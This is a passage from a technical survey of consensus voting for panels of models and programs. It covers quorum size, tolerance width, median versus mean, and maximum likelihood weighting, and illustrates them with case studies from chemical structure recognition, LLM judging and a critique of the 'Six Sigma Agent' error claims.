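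The narrowest result is not always the right one to emit. *Distributed Interval Voting with Node Failures of Various Types* (Parhami, 2007) distinguishes two meanings of an interval. If an interval expresses a preference, any value inside it is acceptable, and the one with the most support is a sensible choice. If it expresses uncertainty about one correct value, the region of highest overlap may exclude that value. For instance, if the true value in the example is 17, three of the intervals contain it, but 15–16 does not.

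For uncertain values, Parhami scans from the left until the counter reaches the required level, then does the same from the right, and returns everything between the two points. With a quorum of 3, this gives 14–18. If at most f of the n intervals miss the true value, at least n − f contain it, so a scan with a quorum of n − f always returns a range that includes it. The two meanings also require different treatment of missing answers. Parhami replaces a missing uncertainty interval with the entire number line, so that it is compatible with any value, and a missing preference with an empty interval, so that it adds no support to any value.

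The guarantee for uncertain values assumes that a sound interval always contains the true value. That is reasonable for an instrument with known error limits, but a language model's stated range has no known error limits. A very wide range also overlaps almost any other range, so the coordinator should count a range towards the quorum only if it is no wider than a set maximum.

### The classical voters

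Engineers of redundant systems have several other ways to turn many outputs into one. *A theoretical investigation of generalized voters for redundant systems* (Lorczak, Caglayan and Eckhardt, 1989) introduced general forms of majority, plurality, median and weighted-average voting. Its inexact majority vote is the "formalised" majority voter. The table applies these voters and two others to the five outputs above, using the all-pairs rule with ε = 1.

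| Voter | What it emits | Can it abstain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalised majority | A value from a group of more than half the panel | Yes | Abstains |
| m-out-of-n | A value from a group of at least m | Yes | Abstains if m = 3; three pairs tie if m = 2 |
| Plurality | A value from the largest group | In some versions, if no two outputs agree | Three pairs tie |
| Median | The middle output | No | 101.6 |
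| Weighted average | An average that favours some outputs | No | 101.2 with the weights described below |
| Maximum likelihood | The answer most probably right, given each model's record | Only with an added threshold | Depends on the records |

An m-out-of-n voter is the quorum rule with m in place of k. Plurality voting chooses the largest group that agrees, but sources differ on what happens when no two outputs agree. The algorithm by Karimi and colleagues reports that there is no agreement, while the "consensus voting" that Tsarev and colleagues describe returns a random output. An operator who wants abstentions should check which version a software library implements.

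The weighted average in the table uses a scheme from Latif-Shabgahi, Hirst and Bennett, in *A Novel Family of Weighted Average Voters for Fault-Tolerant Computer Control Systems*. For two outputs a distance d apart, the degree of agreement is

s = 1 / (1 + (d/a)^q),

where a is the distance at which s falls to one half and q controls how sharply it falls. The weight of each output is its average agreement with the others. With a = 1 and q = 2, the stray 140.0 receives 0.05% of the total weight and the result is 101.2. The plain mean is 108.9.

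In 10,000 simulated cycles with small permanent errors, this scheme gave between 1% and 12% more correct outputs than the earlier distance-based weighting by Lorczak and colleagues. The test favored averaging because the injected errors were spread evenly around zero and tended to cancel. Weighting by distance does not help when a panel splits. If the outputs are 10, 10, 50 and 50, all four get the same weight by symmetry, and the voter emits 30, which no model proposed.

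### Weighting models by their record

Maximum likelihood voting, which Leung proposed in 1995, takes account of how reliable each model has been. Kim, Vouk and McAllister, in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, set out its assumptions. Versions fail independently, exactly one of r possible answers is right, and a version that fails is equally likely to give any of the r − 1 wrong ones. If version i is right with probability p_i, the score for answer j is the product of

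- p_i for every version that gave j, and
- (1 − p_i) / (r − 1) for every version that gave something else.

Dividing by the sum of the scores for all r answers gives the probability that j is right.

Suppose a model that is right 95% of the time answers x, while two models that are each right 60% of the time answer y. If there are only two possible answers, x has an 89% chance of being right. With ten possible answers, y is more likely to be right, by 50% to 47%. With 100, the probability that y is right rises to 92%, because two weak models are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer by chance. A plain vote would choose y in all three cases.

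The basic method always emits an answer, but Leung also described a variant that gives a warning if the highest probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the coordinator would emit y in the case of 100 possible answers and abstain in the other two. If all versions are equally reliable and p is above 1/r, the method simply chooses the largest group. The extra work is therefore worthwhile only when the models differ in ability and the operator has good estimates of those differences.

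Kim and colleagues tested the method on sets drawn from 20 programs for the same avionics task, whose failure rates ran from about 0.4% to 63% and whose failures were strongly correlated. The method usually beat both majority voting and a vote for the largest group. In one exception, with a set of three programs, it was right on 468 of 500 inputs, compared with 482 for the largest-group vote. These results are encouraging for a method that assumes independent failures, but the probabilities it calculates will be too high whenever models share errors.

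### When more than one group qualifies

If the quorum k is more than half of the n models, any two groups that reach it must overlap, because separate groups would need at least 2k models, which is more than n. Overlapping groups can still have different midpoints. If three models return 0, 1 and 2, with a tolerance of ε = 1 and k = 2, then 0 and 1 form a group and so do 1 and 2. A coordinator that emits the midpoint of the first group it finds returns 0.5 or 1.5, depending on where its search starts.

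Two such groups share at least 2k − n members. Any value inside either group is within ε of any shared member, so the two emitted values can differ by at most 2ε. The coordinator still needs a tie rule if it must always give the same result for the same outputs.

For single numbers, the coordinator can break a tie between qualifying groups by emitting the median of the whole panel. When the quorum is above half, each qualifying group spans more than half the places in the sorted list, so the panel's median lies inside every one. For 0, 1 and 2 the coordinator would emit 1, whichever group it found. Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues give a similar example in their work on thresholds that change over time. With outputs of 2.8, 3.4 and 4.0 and a threshold of 0.6, their fixed-threshold voter emitted 3.4, which belongs to both agreeing pairs. The true value was 3, so 2.8 would have been closer, but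 no voter could have determined that from the outputs.

If k is half the panel or less, two qualifying groups can have no members in common. For example, with ε = 0.5 and k = 2, the outputs 10.0, 10.2, 50.0, 50.3 and 73.0 support two answers about 40 apart. Published tie rules would still pick one. Tsarev and colleagues choose at random between equally large groups, while Parhami takes the lowest of the tied intervals. Parhami's rule makes the result repeatable but biases it downwards. Abstaining is better unless one group is clearly larger.

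### Which value to emit

Once a group has won, the coordinator can emit its median, mean, midpoint or most central member. The midpoint is halfway between the lowest and highest members. The most central member, or medoid, is the one with the smallest total distance to the others. For example, if the group is 40.0, 40.1, 40.2, 40.3 and 40.9, with ε = 1, the median and medoid are both 40.2, the mean is 40.3 and the midpoint is 40.45. If the highest member rises to 41.0, the mean rises by 0.02 and the midpoint by 0.05, but the median and medoid don't change. This resistance to one extreme value matters even more when a model may be submitting a value meant to skew the result.

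Means and midpoints can also produce a value that no model gave. Karimi and colleagues note that designers of safety-critical systems tend to prefer voters that select an existing output, partly for this reason. An average may not be a possible value when the answer is a count of people or a standard pipe size. If each model explains its answer, an average also gives the user a number that none of the explanations supports.

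The one advantage of averaging is that the mean is more accurate than the median when errors are independent and normally distributed. The median's typical error is then about 16% larger with three outputs and 20% larger with five. Inside an agreeing group, where values are already close, the gain from averaging is usually small compared with the risk that the whole group is wrong.

### How far the emitted value can be from the truth

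Let t be the true value and v the emitted value. Suppose at least one member x of an all-pairs group is within δ of t. Any of the four choices lies between the group's lowest and highest members, so v is no more than ε from x. Then

|v − t| ≤ |v − x| + |x − t| ≤ ε + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.2, the emitted value is at most 1.2 from the truth. The bound is 2ε + δ under the centre rule and (m − 1)ε + δ for a chain of m members. The midpoint has a tighter bound than the other choices, ε/2 + δ, because it is never more than ε/2 from any member.

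Kim and colleagues describe a case that reaches the limit. Five programs return 3.4, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.3, which agree within about 0.1, but the correct output is 3.5, give or take 0.1, so only 3.4 is acceptable. The median, 3.3, is off by 0.2, which is the sum of ε and δ when both are 0.1. Choosing an output at random succeeds one time in five. Kim and colleagues found that choosing the output of the program with the best record usually did better than choosing at random, though not always.

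The bound is stronger if more than half the group's members are within δ of t, because the median is then also within δ of t, whatever the value of ε. Suppose the group has an odd number of members and its median is above t + δ. Then more than half the group, the median and every member above it, would be more than δ from t, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for a median below t − δ. In a group with an even number of members, the accurate values are consecutive in the sorted list and fill more than half of it, so they include both middle values, whose average is also within δ of t.

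The mean has a weaker guarantee than the median. If a fraction b of the group is more than δ from the true value, the mean can be off by as much as δ + bε, because each of those members is still within ε of an accurate one. For example, if the true value is 100 and a group contains 100, 100 and 101, the median is right and the mean is off by 0.33.

Both bounds hold only if the group contains accurate members, which the coordinator cannot check. If every member makes the same mistake, a small ε guarantees only that the emitted value is close to that mistake.

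### Median and mean on a panel of judges

The choice between median and mean affects results in practice, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *DLawBench*. They used GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge simulated legal consultations. Each judge checked a consultation against a list of specific requirements and scored it by the share it met. The benchmark takes the median of the three scores. Zhang and colleagues calculated what would have changed with the mean, across a reported 168,383 three-judge scores.

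| Measure | Average difference between mean and median | Share differing by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact Coverage | 0.037 | 27.3% |
| Inquiry | 0.061 | 50.3% |
| Fact Resolution | 0.035 | 25.9% |
| Issue Resolution | 0.066 | 51.3% |
| Fidelity | 0.037 | 28.7% |

All scores run from 0 to 1. The differences were largest for Inquiry, which measures whether the model asked the client the right questions, and Issue Resolution, which measures whether its memo dealt with the important legal points. These two measures require the most professional judgment. The stated total is uncertain because the counts for the individual measures, including two derived ones left out of the table, add up to 195,451. The figures for each measure do not depend on that total.

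In the most extreme pattern, two judges give 1 and the third gives 0. The median is then 1 and the mean is 0.67, which no judge gave. Zhang and colleagues prefer the median for this reason. Their comparison shows how often the choice matters, but not which rule is more accurate, because it has no reference scores.

The benchmark uses the mean instead of the median when a model has only two judges. This happens for 8 of the 26 models tested, because a judge does not score models from its own vendor. If the two judges give 1 and 0, the score is 0.5, the kind of intermediate value that the median was supposed to avoid. The benchmark also does not require the judges to agree. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have a median of 0.5, but a quorum rule with a tolerance of 0.1 would have flagged them as a disagreement.

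Judges can also agree on a total score while disagreeing about its parts. Suppose three judges each accept a different one of three requirements. All three scores are 0.33, and so is the median. A majority vote on each requirement would give a score of 0, because only one judge accepted each. If the judges return their decision on each requirement, the coordinator should compare those decisions before it compares totals.

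### Choosing by type of answer

Medians and means need numbers, so a coordinator that handles questions with different types of answers needs several methods. In their forecasting panels, Chetlapalli and colleagues used plurality for categories, the median for numbers, and the answer with the highest average similarity to the others for sets and ordered lists.

Suppose three models return the sets {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, b}. With F1 as the similarity, the first two sets score 0.67 against each other, and each scores 0.80 against the third. The averages are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.80, so the method emits {a, b}, which contains only the items all three models listed. The method would still emit one of the sets if the three had nothing in common. To allow abstention, the coordinator can first look for k sets whose pairwise similarities all exceed a cut-off, then emit the most central member of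 that group, or abstain if no such group exists.

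## How the quorum size trades wrong answers against missing ones

Raising the quorum, for example from three models to four, can only remove answers, not add them, because any four models that agree include three that agree. Some of the removed answers are right and some are wrong, so the tradeoff can be measured by the number of correct answers lost for each wrong one avoided.

### Independent errors and two possible answers

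Suppose each of n models is right with probability p, and one model's mistake says nothing about whether another will make one. The chance that a particular set of j models is right while the other n − j are wrong is p^j (1 − p)^(n−j). There are C(n, j) = n! / (j! (n − j)!) such sets, so the chance that exactly j models are right is

P(j) = C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j).

This is the binomial distribution. If the question has only two possible answers, all the wrong models agree with each other. For a quorum k of more than half the panel:

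- correct emission = P(k) + P(k+1) + … + P(n);
- wrong emission = P(0) + P(1) + … + P(n−k), because at least k models are wrong when at most n − k are right;
- abstention = whatever remains.

With five models that are each right 80% of the time, the formulas give these results.

| Quorum | Correct emission | Wrong emission | Abstention | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% | 94.2% |
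| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.67% | 25.6% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.03% | 67.2% | 99.9% |

Raising the quorum from three to four withdraws the answers that won 3–2. The right answer wins 3–2 on 20.5% of questions and the wrong one on 5.1%, so the operator loses four correct answers for each wrong one avoided. Raising it from four to five also withdraws the answers that won 4–1, which loses 64 correct answers for each wrong one avoided.

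When there are two possible answers and each model is right with probability p, the odds that the winning side of a j to n − j vote is right are (p / (1 − p))^(2j − n) to 1. The exponent is the winning margin, so for a given p only the margin matters. If a single model is right 80% of the time, a 3–2 vote is also right 80% of the time. A 4–1 vote and a 3–0 vote, which both have a margin of three, are right 98.5% of the time.

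This holds only if the models are right more than half the time. At p = 40%, precision is 32% with a quorum of three and 12% with unanimity, because the models agree on the wrong answer more often than on the right one.

A larger panel also reduces errors, but mostly when its members are already good. Parhami's *New Designs for Voting Networks Based on the Boyer-Moore Majority-Finding Algorithm* gives formulas for the chance that correct outputs fall short of a majority among three, five or seven computing channels. The formulas give 10.4%, 5.8% and 3.3% if each channel errs 20% of the time, and 0.73%, 0.12% and 0.02% if each errs 5% of the time. Parhami treats these as upper bounds, since some faults do not change the output.

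### More possible answers

With more than two possible answers, models can be wrong without agreeing. Suppose, as in maximum likelihood voting, that a wrong model is equally likely to pick any of w wrong answers. Each particular wrong answer then gets a given model's vote with probability u = (1 − p) / w. No two answers can both reach a quorum above half, so their chances add up:

wrong emission = w × [C(n, k) u^k (1 − u)^(n−k) + … + C(n, n) u^n].

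The formula for correct emissions stays the same. For the same five models:

| Quorum | Correct emission | Wrong, 2 possible answers | Wrong, 5 possible answers | Wrong, 10 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0.46% | 0.10% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.67% | 0.012% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 0.000005% |

With ten possible answers, a quorum of three is very precise, and raising it to four loses more than 200 correct answers for each wrong one avoided. Even a quorum below half can work if there are enough possible answers. With 100 possible answers, two or more models give the same wrong answer on at most 0.4% of questions, while at least two are right on 99.3%. McAllister and colleagues proposed a "consensus majority" strategy that adapts to the number of possible outputs and the reliability of the versions.

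However, real mistakes are not spread evenly across the wrong answers. If models choose one wrong answer much more often than the others, a ten-option question can behave almost like a two-option one.

### Four programs reading molecules

*VERDICT* measured this trade-off on images from American Chemical Society (ACS) journals, using four programs that differ in architecture and training data. DECIMER, MolScribe and MolNexTR are public, and the fourth is an in-house vision-language model that the team fine-tuned for the task. The team had reference structures for 331 images, of which 263 showed a complete molecule. None of the molecules in those 263 images appeared in the in-house model's training data.

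A returned structure counted as correct if its identifier matched the reference. With a quorum of one, the coordinator answered every question with the structure that had the most votes, breaking ties by a fixed priority order among the programs. The last column of the table is calculated from the counts and compares each row with the one above.

| Quorum | Emitted | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Precision | Correct answers lost per wrong one avoided |
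|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 263 | 196 | 67 | 100% | 74.5% | – |
| 2 of 4 | 215 | 191 | 24 | 81.7% | 88.8% | 0.1 |
| 3 of 4 | 137 | 135 | 2 | 52.1% | 98.5% | 2.5 |
| 4 of 4 | 59 | 58 | 1 | 22.4% | 98.3% | 77 |

Requiring a second vote removes 43 wrong structures and only five correct ones. Requiring a third removes 22 wrong structures and 56 correct ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong structure does more than 2.5 times the harm of a missing one. Requiring a fourth removes one wrong structure and 77 correct ones. Precision appears to dip slightly at unanimity, but with only 59 images the 95% interval is wide, from 91.0% to 99.7%.

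*VERDICT* therefore keeps both a quorum of two, for building a large collection, and a quorum of three, for uses where errors would be harmful. The other 68 images showed generic structures, which the system should reject. One of them received two matching votes, and none received three.

These results provide a check on the binomial model. The programs were right on 37.6%, 61.6%, 64.3% and 70.7% of the images. If they had been right independently of one another, at least two would have been right on 81% of images, at least three on 45% and all four on 11%. The actual rates of correct emissions were 73%, 51% and 22%. They probably differ because some images are easy for every program and others are hard for every program, which makes unanimity more common than it would be if the programs were independent.

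In tests of language models, each extra vote required also removes more correct answers per wrong one than the last. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the four-model panel in *LLMs as a Jury* had 98.5% precision at 94.2% coverage with a quorum of three, and 99.5% at 85.0% with unanimity. Going from answering everything to a quorum of three removed about one correct answer per wrong one, and going on to unanimity removed about eight. On GPQA, the same two steps removed 0.3 and 1.8. Unanimity therefore still removed fairly few correct answers per wrong one there, but it reached a precision of only 76.9%, and a panel of four cannot require more votes.

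### The same quorums on other images

*VERDICT* also applies its quorums, without adjusting them, to patent figures (CLEF-IP), structures it describes as hand-drawn (UOB) and a set derived from US patents (USPTO). These results come from a second implementation, so the ACS row differs slightly from the table above.

| Image set | Images | Best single program | Panel, answering everything | Quorum of 2: coverage / precision | Quorum of 3: coverage / precision |
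|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | 263 | 70.7% | 74.1% | 81.0% / 89.2% | 52.5% / 97.8% |
| CLEF-IP | 444 | 91.7% | 92.3% | 98.2% / 93.3% | 85.4% / 95.8% |
| UOB | 500 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 99.4% / 97.8% | 95.0% / 99.2% |
| USPTO | 494 | 92.1% | 91.5% | 92.3% / 97.4% | 76.3% / 98.9% |

The panel gains little over its best member when it has to answer every item. With a quorum of three, the error rate among the answers it gives falls by a factor of 11.8 on ACS, 7.7 on USPTO, 3.0 on UOB and 1.8 on CLEF-IP.

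Precision at a quorum of three stays between 95.8% and 99.2% across collections, but coverage ranges from 52.5% to 95.0%, so an operator should not expect the coverage measured on one collection to hold on the next. The high precision on UOB is also due in large part to its images being easy, since the panel is right on 97.6% of them without a quorum. The three additional sets come from the first 500 stored rows of each benchmark and are not random samples, so the results may not hold for the full benchmarks.

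A later audit suggests that accuracy is less consistent for labels with two votes than for those with three or more. A chemist who did not know how many votes each label had received checked 400 labels from open-access articles. Among the labels that could be scored, those with at least three votes were right 99.5% of the time, close to the ACS figure. Those with exactly two votes were right 95.8% of the time, compared with 71.8% on ACS.

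### Adding a fifth program

The team then added a fifth program, OCSRGlyph, and changed nothing else. On ACS, precision at a quorum of three fell from 97.8% to 95.5%. This may be because a quorum of three requires 75% agreement among four programs but only 60% among five, so the drop doesn't show that the new program was harmful.

| Rule | Agreement fraction | ACS: coverage / precision | CLEF-IP: coverage / precision | USPTO: coverage / precision |
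|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 67.3% / 95.5% | 94.8% / 96.2% | 90.5% / 98.9% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 52.5% / 97.8% | 85.4% / 95.8% | 76.3% / 98.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 42.2% / 99.1% | 81.8% / 98.4% | 75.5% / 98.9% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 22.8% / 98.3% | 53.1% / 97.9% | 43.1% / 100% |

Coverage falls from row to row in every column because the quorum rules are nested. If three of the original four programs agree, three of the five agree, so the three-of-five rule produces an answer whenever the three-of-four rule does. If four of the five agree, at least three of them belong to the original four, so the three-of-four rule produces an answer whenever the four-of-five rule does. This holds however accurate the programs are and whether or not their errors are independent.

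Relaxing the rule from three of four to three of five produced answers for 39 more ACS images, 34 of them right and five wrong. Errors rose from three in 138 answers to eight in 177. *VERDICT* notes that the difference in precision could be due to chance. The number of wrong answers, though, could only stay the same or rise.

Adding a fifth program is useful if the quorum rises too. A four-of-five quorum covers nearly twice as many ACS images as a four-of-four quorum, with precision at least as high. On USPTO, it covers 75.5% instead of 43.1%, but its precision is 1.1 points lower.

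*VERDICT* concludes that operators should state the agreement fraction together with the panel size, and should recalibrate whenever the panel changes. The panel size matters because the same fraction can give different precision. For independent models that are right 80% of the time on two-answer questions, a 60% quorum has a precision of 94.2% when it is three of five models and 99.3% when it is six of ten.

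### Vetoes and one-sided quorums

Unanimity gives every member a veto, even a member that knows nothing about the question. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) tested this in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of several "teacher" models. The aim was to keep the teachers' shared way of telling jokes while removing unwanted prefixes specific to individual teachers.

Its quorum works on probabilities instead of finished answers. The score of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is the highest probability that at least q teachers meet or exceed. If four teachers gave a token probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, its score would be 0.4 with q = 3 and 0 with q = 4, which requires unanimity.

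In *Defense via Consensus*, one teacher model had never learned the jokes. When all the teachers had to agree, the joke marker appeared in none of 128 outputs. With a quorum of three, it appeared in 104, and the unwanted prefixes appeared in none. A student model that learned from the quorum's outputs produced the marker in 115 of 128. The paper warns that a quorum small enough to keep a behaviour that one teacher lacks will also admit an unwanted behaviour if enough teachers share it.

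The quorum can also differ between answers. When researchers screen papers for a systematic review, missing a relevant paper is usually worse than reading an irrelevant one. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes earlier work by Thode and colleagues, who kept a paper if any one of their models voted to include it, so the quorum was one model for "include" and all of them for "exclude". This rule found more of the relevant papers but let in more irrelevant ones.

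Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are relevant, and two independent models each correctly judge 80% of the relevant papers and 80% of the irrelevant ones. One model alone keeps 80 relevant papers and 180 irrelevant ones. Keeping a paper if either model votes for it keeps 96 relevant and 324 irrelevant papers. Requiring both votes keeps 64 relevant and 36 irrelevant papers.

### Members that do not answer

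The table compares a fixed quorum of three with a quorum of 60% of the answers that arrive, when some members of a panel of five time out or return something unusable. As before, the models are right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

| Answers that arrive | Fixed quorum of 3: coverage / precision | Votes needed for 60% of arrivals | 60% of arrivals: coverage / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
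| 5 | 100% / 94.2% | 3 | 100% / 94.2% |
| 4 | 84.6% / 96.8% | 3 | 84.6% / 96.8% |
| 3 | 52.0% / 98.5% | 2 | 100% / 89.6% |
| 2 | always abstains | 2 | 68.0% / 94.1% |
| 1 | always abstains | 1 | 100% / 80.0% |

With a fixed quorum, missing members reduce coverage, but the answers that remain are more reliable. Under the fraction rule, precision jumps up and down because the number of votes needed must be a whole number. In the last row, the coordinator accepts a single model's answer.

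The table assumes that answers go missing at random, but a model may well time out more often on hard questions, which take longer to work through. The fraction rule would then require the fewest votes on the questions where the models are least reliable.

*VERDICT* discards unusable outputs but still requires two or three votes. MolNexTR returned an answer for only 79.5% of the ACS images, so for the remaining fifth or so, a quorum of three required every other program to agree. The open-access articles had far fewer usable votes, an average of 1.7 per image, which must partly explain why only 21% of those images received a label.

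An operator who prefers a fractional quorum can limit the damage by also requiring a minimum number of answers to arrive. Operators can also keep a spare model ready, but replacing a member changes the panel and requires recalibration.

### The Six Sigma Agent's claim

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make an unusually strong claim for this kind of voting in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Their system breaks a job into small steps, sends each step to several cheap models, groups the answers by embedding similarity and chooses from the largest group. It starts with five answers and collects up to 13 if the vote is contested. They report that a 5% error rate per step falls to 0.11% with five answers and, with 13, to 3.4 per million, the "Six Sigma" standard in manufacturing.

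The calculation adds up the binomial probabilities of every outcome in which a majority of answers are wrong. With five answers and a 5% error rate, it gives 0.116%, close to the reported figure. With nine answers it gives 33 errors per million, while Patel and colleagues list 80. With 13 it gives 1.0 per million, while they list 3.4.

The paper lists these rates as experimental results, but they appear to be calculated. Its appendix says they "follow directly from the binomial probability formula" and doesn't give the number of test runs. Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 consecutive steps without an error.

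The whole improvement from 5% to a few per million rests on independent errors. The division of the job into steps and the use of cheap models do not depend on that assumption, but they do not produce the improvement either. Patel and colleagues also offer a formula for dependent errors, in which all the models share one outcome with probability ρ and err independently otherwise:

error = (1 − ρ) × independent error + ρ × single-model error.

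The estimated correlation ρ between models from different families is about 0.08. With 13 answers, the formula gives an error rate of 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the claimed rate. More answers would not help, because the second term does not shrink as the panel grows. The correlation may also be higher, since *LLMs as a Jury* measured an average of 0.47 between families on its benchmarks.

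Patel and colleagues say that the design tolerates a correlation of about 0.99 with 11 answers. This looks like an algebra mistake, because their expression equals one minus the tolerable correlation. With 11 answers, even independent errors exceed the target. Solving their formula correctly for 13 answers gives a tolerable correlation of about 0.00005.

The coordinator accepts a group that holds at least 60% of the answers, so a 3–2 vote passes without collecting more answers, although the paper elsewhere gives 3–2 as an example of a contested vote. Even if every 3–2 vote led to more answers, wrong majorities of 4–1 and 5–0 would still pass. With independent errors, these majorities occur 30 times per million in the worst case, where all wrong answers match. The published algorithm also calculates the 60% from the answers received rather than the calls made, so if two of five calls return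 nothing, two matching answers out of three are enough.

The reported votes do not fit the assumptions either. About 11% of steps needed more answers. If each model erred independently 5% of the time, a panel of five would fail to reach three matching answers on at most 0.12% of steps, and four on about 2.3%. Either the models erred more often or less independently than the calculation assumes, or the embedding comparison treated answers that meant the same thing as different.

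## How the width of the tolerance changes what is accepted

If the tolerance ε is too small, correct answers that differ only by noise fail to agree and the coordinator abstains. If ε is too large, wrong answers that happen to lie near each other form a group.

Widening the tolerance makes it easier to reach a quorum, but it can also change the answer the coordinator emits. Suppose the true value is 40, the quorum is 2 and the outputs are 40.0, 40.1, 42.0, 42.8 and 43.0. With ε = 0.15, only the first two agree, and the coordinator emits about 40. With ε = 1, the other three form a larger group, and a coordinator that picks the largest group emits their median, 42.8. Widening can also reduce coverage if the coordinator abstains whenever two separate groups qualify. Given the outputs 10.0, 10.2, 50.0 and 50.6, such a coordinator answers at ε = 0.5, where only the first two agree, but abstains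 at ε = 1, where the last two also agree.

### Correct answers that a tight tolerance rejects

Suppose two models are both right apart from independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between their outputs is then normal with standard deviation σ√2, so the chance that they agree is

2Φ(ε / (σ√2)) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If three models must all agree, the chance is lower, because the tolerance then has to cover the gap between the highest and lowest of three outputs.

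| Tolerance | Two correct models agree | Three correct models all agree |
|---|---|---|
| ε = σ | 52% | 24% |
| ε = 2σ | 84% | 67% |
| ε = 3σ | 97% | 91% |

An operator who sets ε equal to the noise of a single model rejects about half of the correct pairs and three quarters of the correct trios.

The formula assumes that each model's noise averages to zero. If one model's outputs average 2σ higher than the other's, the chance of agreement at ε = 2σ drops from 84% to 50%, and restoring it to 84% requires a tolerance of 3.4σ. Measuring this constant difference and subtracting it before comparing works better than widening the tolerance. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, tested this kind of correction on judges that were consistently harsher or more lenient than others. Calibration removed the offsets, and in the worst case the share of false fails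 at a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%. It did not remove the disagreement specific to each judge, which the tolerance still has to cover.

### Wrong answers that agree by chance

Now suppose k models are all wrong and their answers fall independently and evenly over some range. Let w be ε as a share of that range. The k answers fit into one tolerance band if the k − 1 higher ones all lie within w of the lowest. Any of the k models can be the lowest, which gives k × w^(k−1) × (1 − w) when the lowest answer is not in the top w of the range. If it is in the top w, the others must be there too, which adds w^k. The total is

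k·w^(k−1) − (k−1)·w^k.

The probability that three models agree by chance is 0.12% at a tolerance of w = 0.02 and 2.8% at w = 0.1. Making the tolerance five times as wide therefore makes chance agreement about 24 times as likely.

The result depends heavily on the assumed range. If an operator assumes that wrong answers range from 0 to 1,000 and sets ε = 20, then w is 0.02. If the wrong answers actually fall between 400 and 500, w is 0.2 and the chance for three models is 10.4%, almost 90 times the estimate.

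Wrong answers are more likely to reach a quorum of three on a panel of five than on a panel of three, because five models contain ten different trios. Multiplying the probability for one trio by ten gives an upper limit, known as the union bound, of 1.2% at w = 0.02 and 28% at w = 0.1. The true probability is lower because several trios can agree at once, and the bound counts each of them.

The exact tool is the scan statistic, which describes how tightly random points cluster as a window of fixed width slides over them. Yuan (2026), in *Exact Closed-Form Formulae for Linear and Circular Continuous Scan Statistics*, derives a general formula for clusters of three. For five points and w up to one half, it simplifies to

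1 − (1 − 2w)³ (1 + 6w − 6w²),

which gives 1.1% at w = 0.02 and 21% at w = 0.1. The union bound is therefore good enough for narrow tolerances and much too pessimistic for wide ones.

These figures apply only when all five models are wrong. If each model errs independently 20% of the time, at least three are wrong on 5.8% of questions. The wrong models form a quorum of three on 0.009% of all questions at w = 0.02 and on 0.21% at w = 0.1. The 0.21% rate lies between the rates calculated earlier for the same panel on questions with five and ten possible answers, so a wide enough tolerance makes a numerical question something like a multiple-choice one.

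### How the quorum and the tolerance offset each other

The table gives the chance that five wrong, evenly spread answers contain a group large enough for each quorum.

| Quorum | w = 0.02 | w = 0.05 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 34% | 67% | 92% |
| 3 of 5 | 1.1% | 6.3% | 21% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.015% | 0.23% | 1.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00008% | 0.003% | 0.05% |

Raising the quorum from three votes to four allows the tolerance to widen from 0.02 to 0.088 at the same 1.1% risk. A quorum of two on this panel needs a very narrow tolerance, since even w = 0.02 lets a wrong pair through a third of the time.

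A higher quorum also needs a wider tolerance to keep correct answers in agreement. Suppose σ is 1% of the range of wrong answers, all models must agree, and the operator wants correct models to do so 90% of the time.

| Models that must all agree | Tolerance needed | Chance that the same number of wrong answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3σ | 4.6% |
| 3 | 2.9σ | 0.25% |
| 4 | 3.2σ | 0.013% |
| 5 | 3.5σ | 0.0007% |

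The tolerance grows by half between the first row and the last, while the risk falls by a factor of more than 6,000. On these assumptions, more votes with a slightly wider band protect far better than few votes with a narrow band. However, as the previous section noted, requiring more votes means more models have to be right at the same time.

### Why real wrong answers agree more often

Real mistakes are rarely spread evenly over a range. Models guess round numbers, are off by a factor of ten, or report the right quantity in the wrong unit, so the figures that assume an even spread are optimistic.

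Narrowing the tolerance doesn't reduce errors from shared unit slips, because models that make the same slip give identical answers. If each wrong model has a 20% chance of making the same factor-of-ten slip, three wrong models all make it 0.8% of the time, nearly seven times the 0.12% that the formula gives at w = 0.02.

When wrong models guess round numbers, their chance of agreeing rises in jumps as the tolerance ε widens. Suppose two wrong models each independently guess one of the ten values 10, 20, …, 100 with equal probability. They match 10% of the time even with a tolerance of zero. The chance stays at 10% until ε reaches 10, when neighbouring guesses also match and it rises to 28%. If models are likely to round their guesses, the tolerance should be smaller than the rounding step.

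A single model's wrong answers also tend to cluster. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) showed models different renderings of the same content and measured how far their wrong answers scattered. On its scale, 1 means that all the wrong answers are the same and 2 means that they split evenly between two alternatives. Where a model's most common answer was wrong, the median was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. These medians are far from an even spread, although different models may scatter more than one model does across renderings. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026), which studies how models read charts, likewise treats miscomputed sums and misread pie slices as systematic distortions. Two models that distort a chart in the same way will return nearly the same wrong number.

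### Agreement with each other and closeness to the truth

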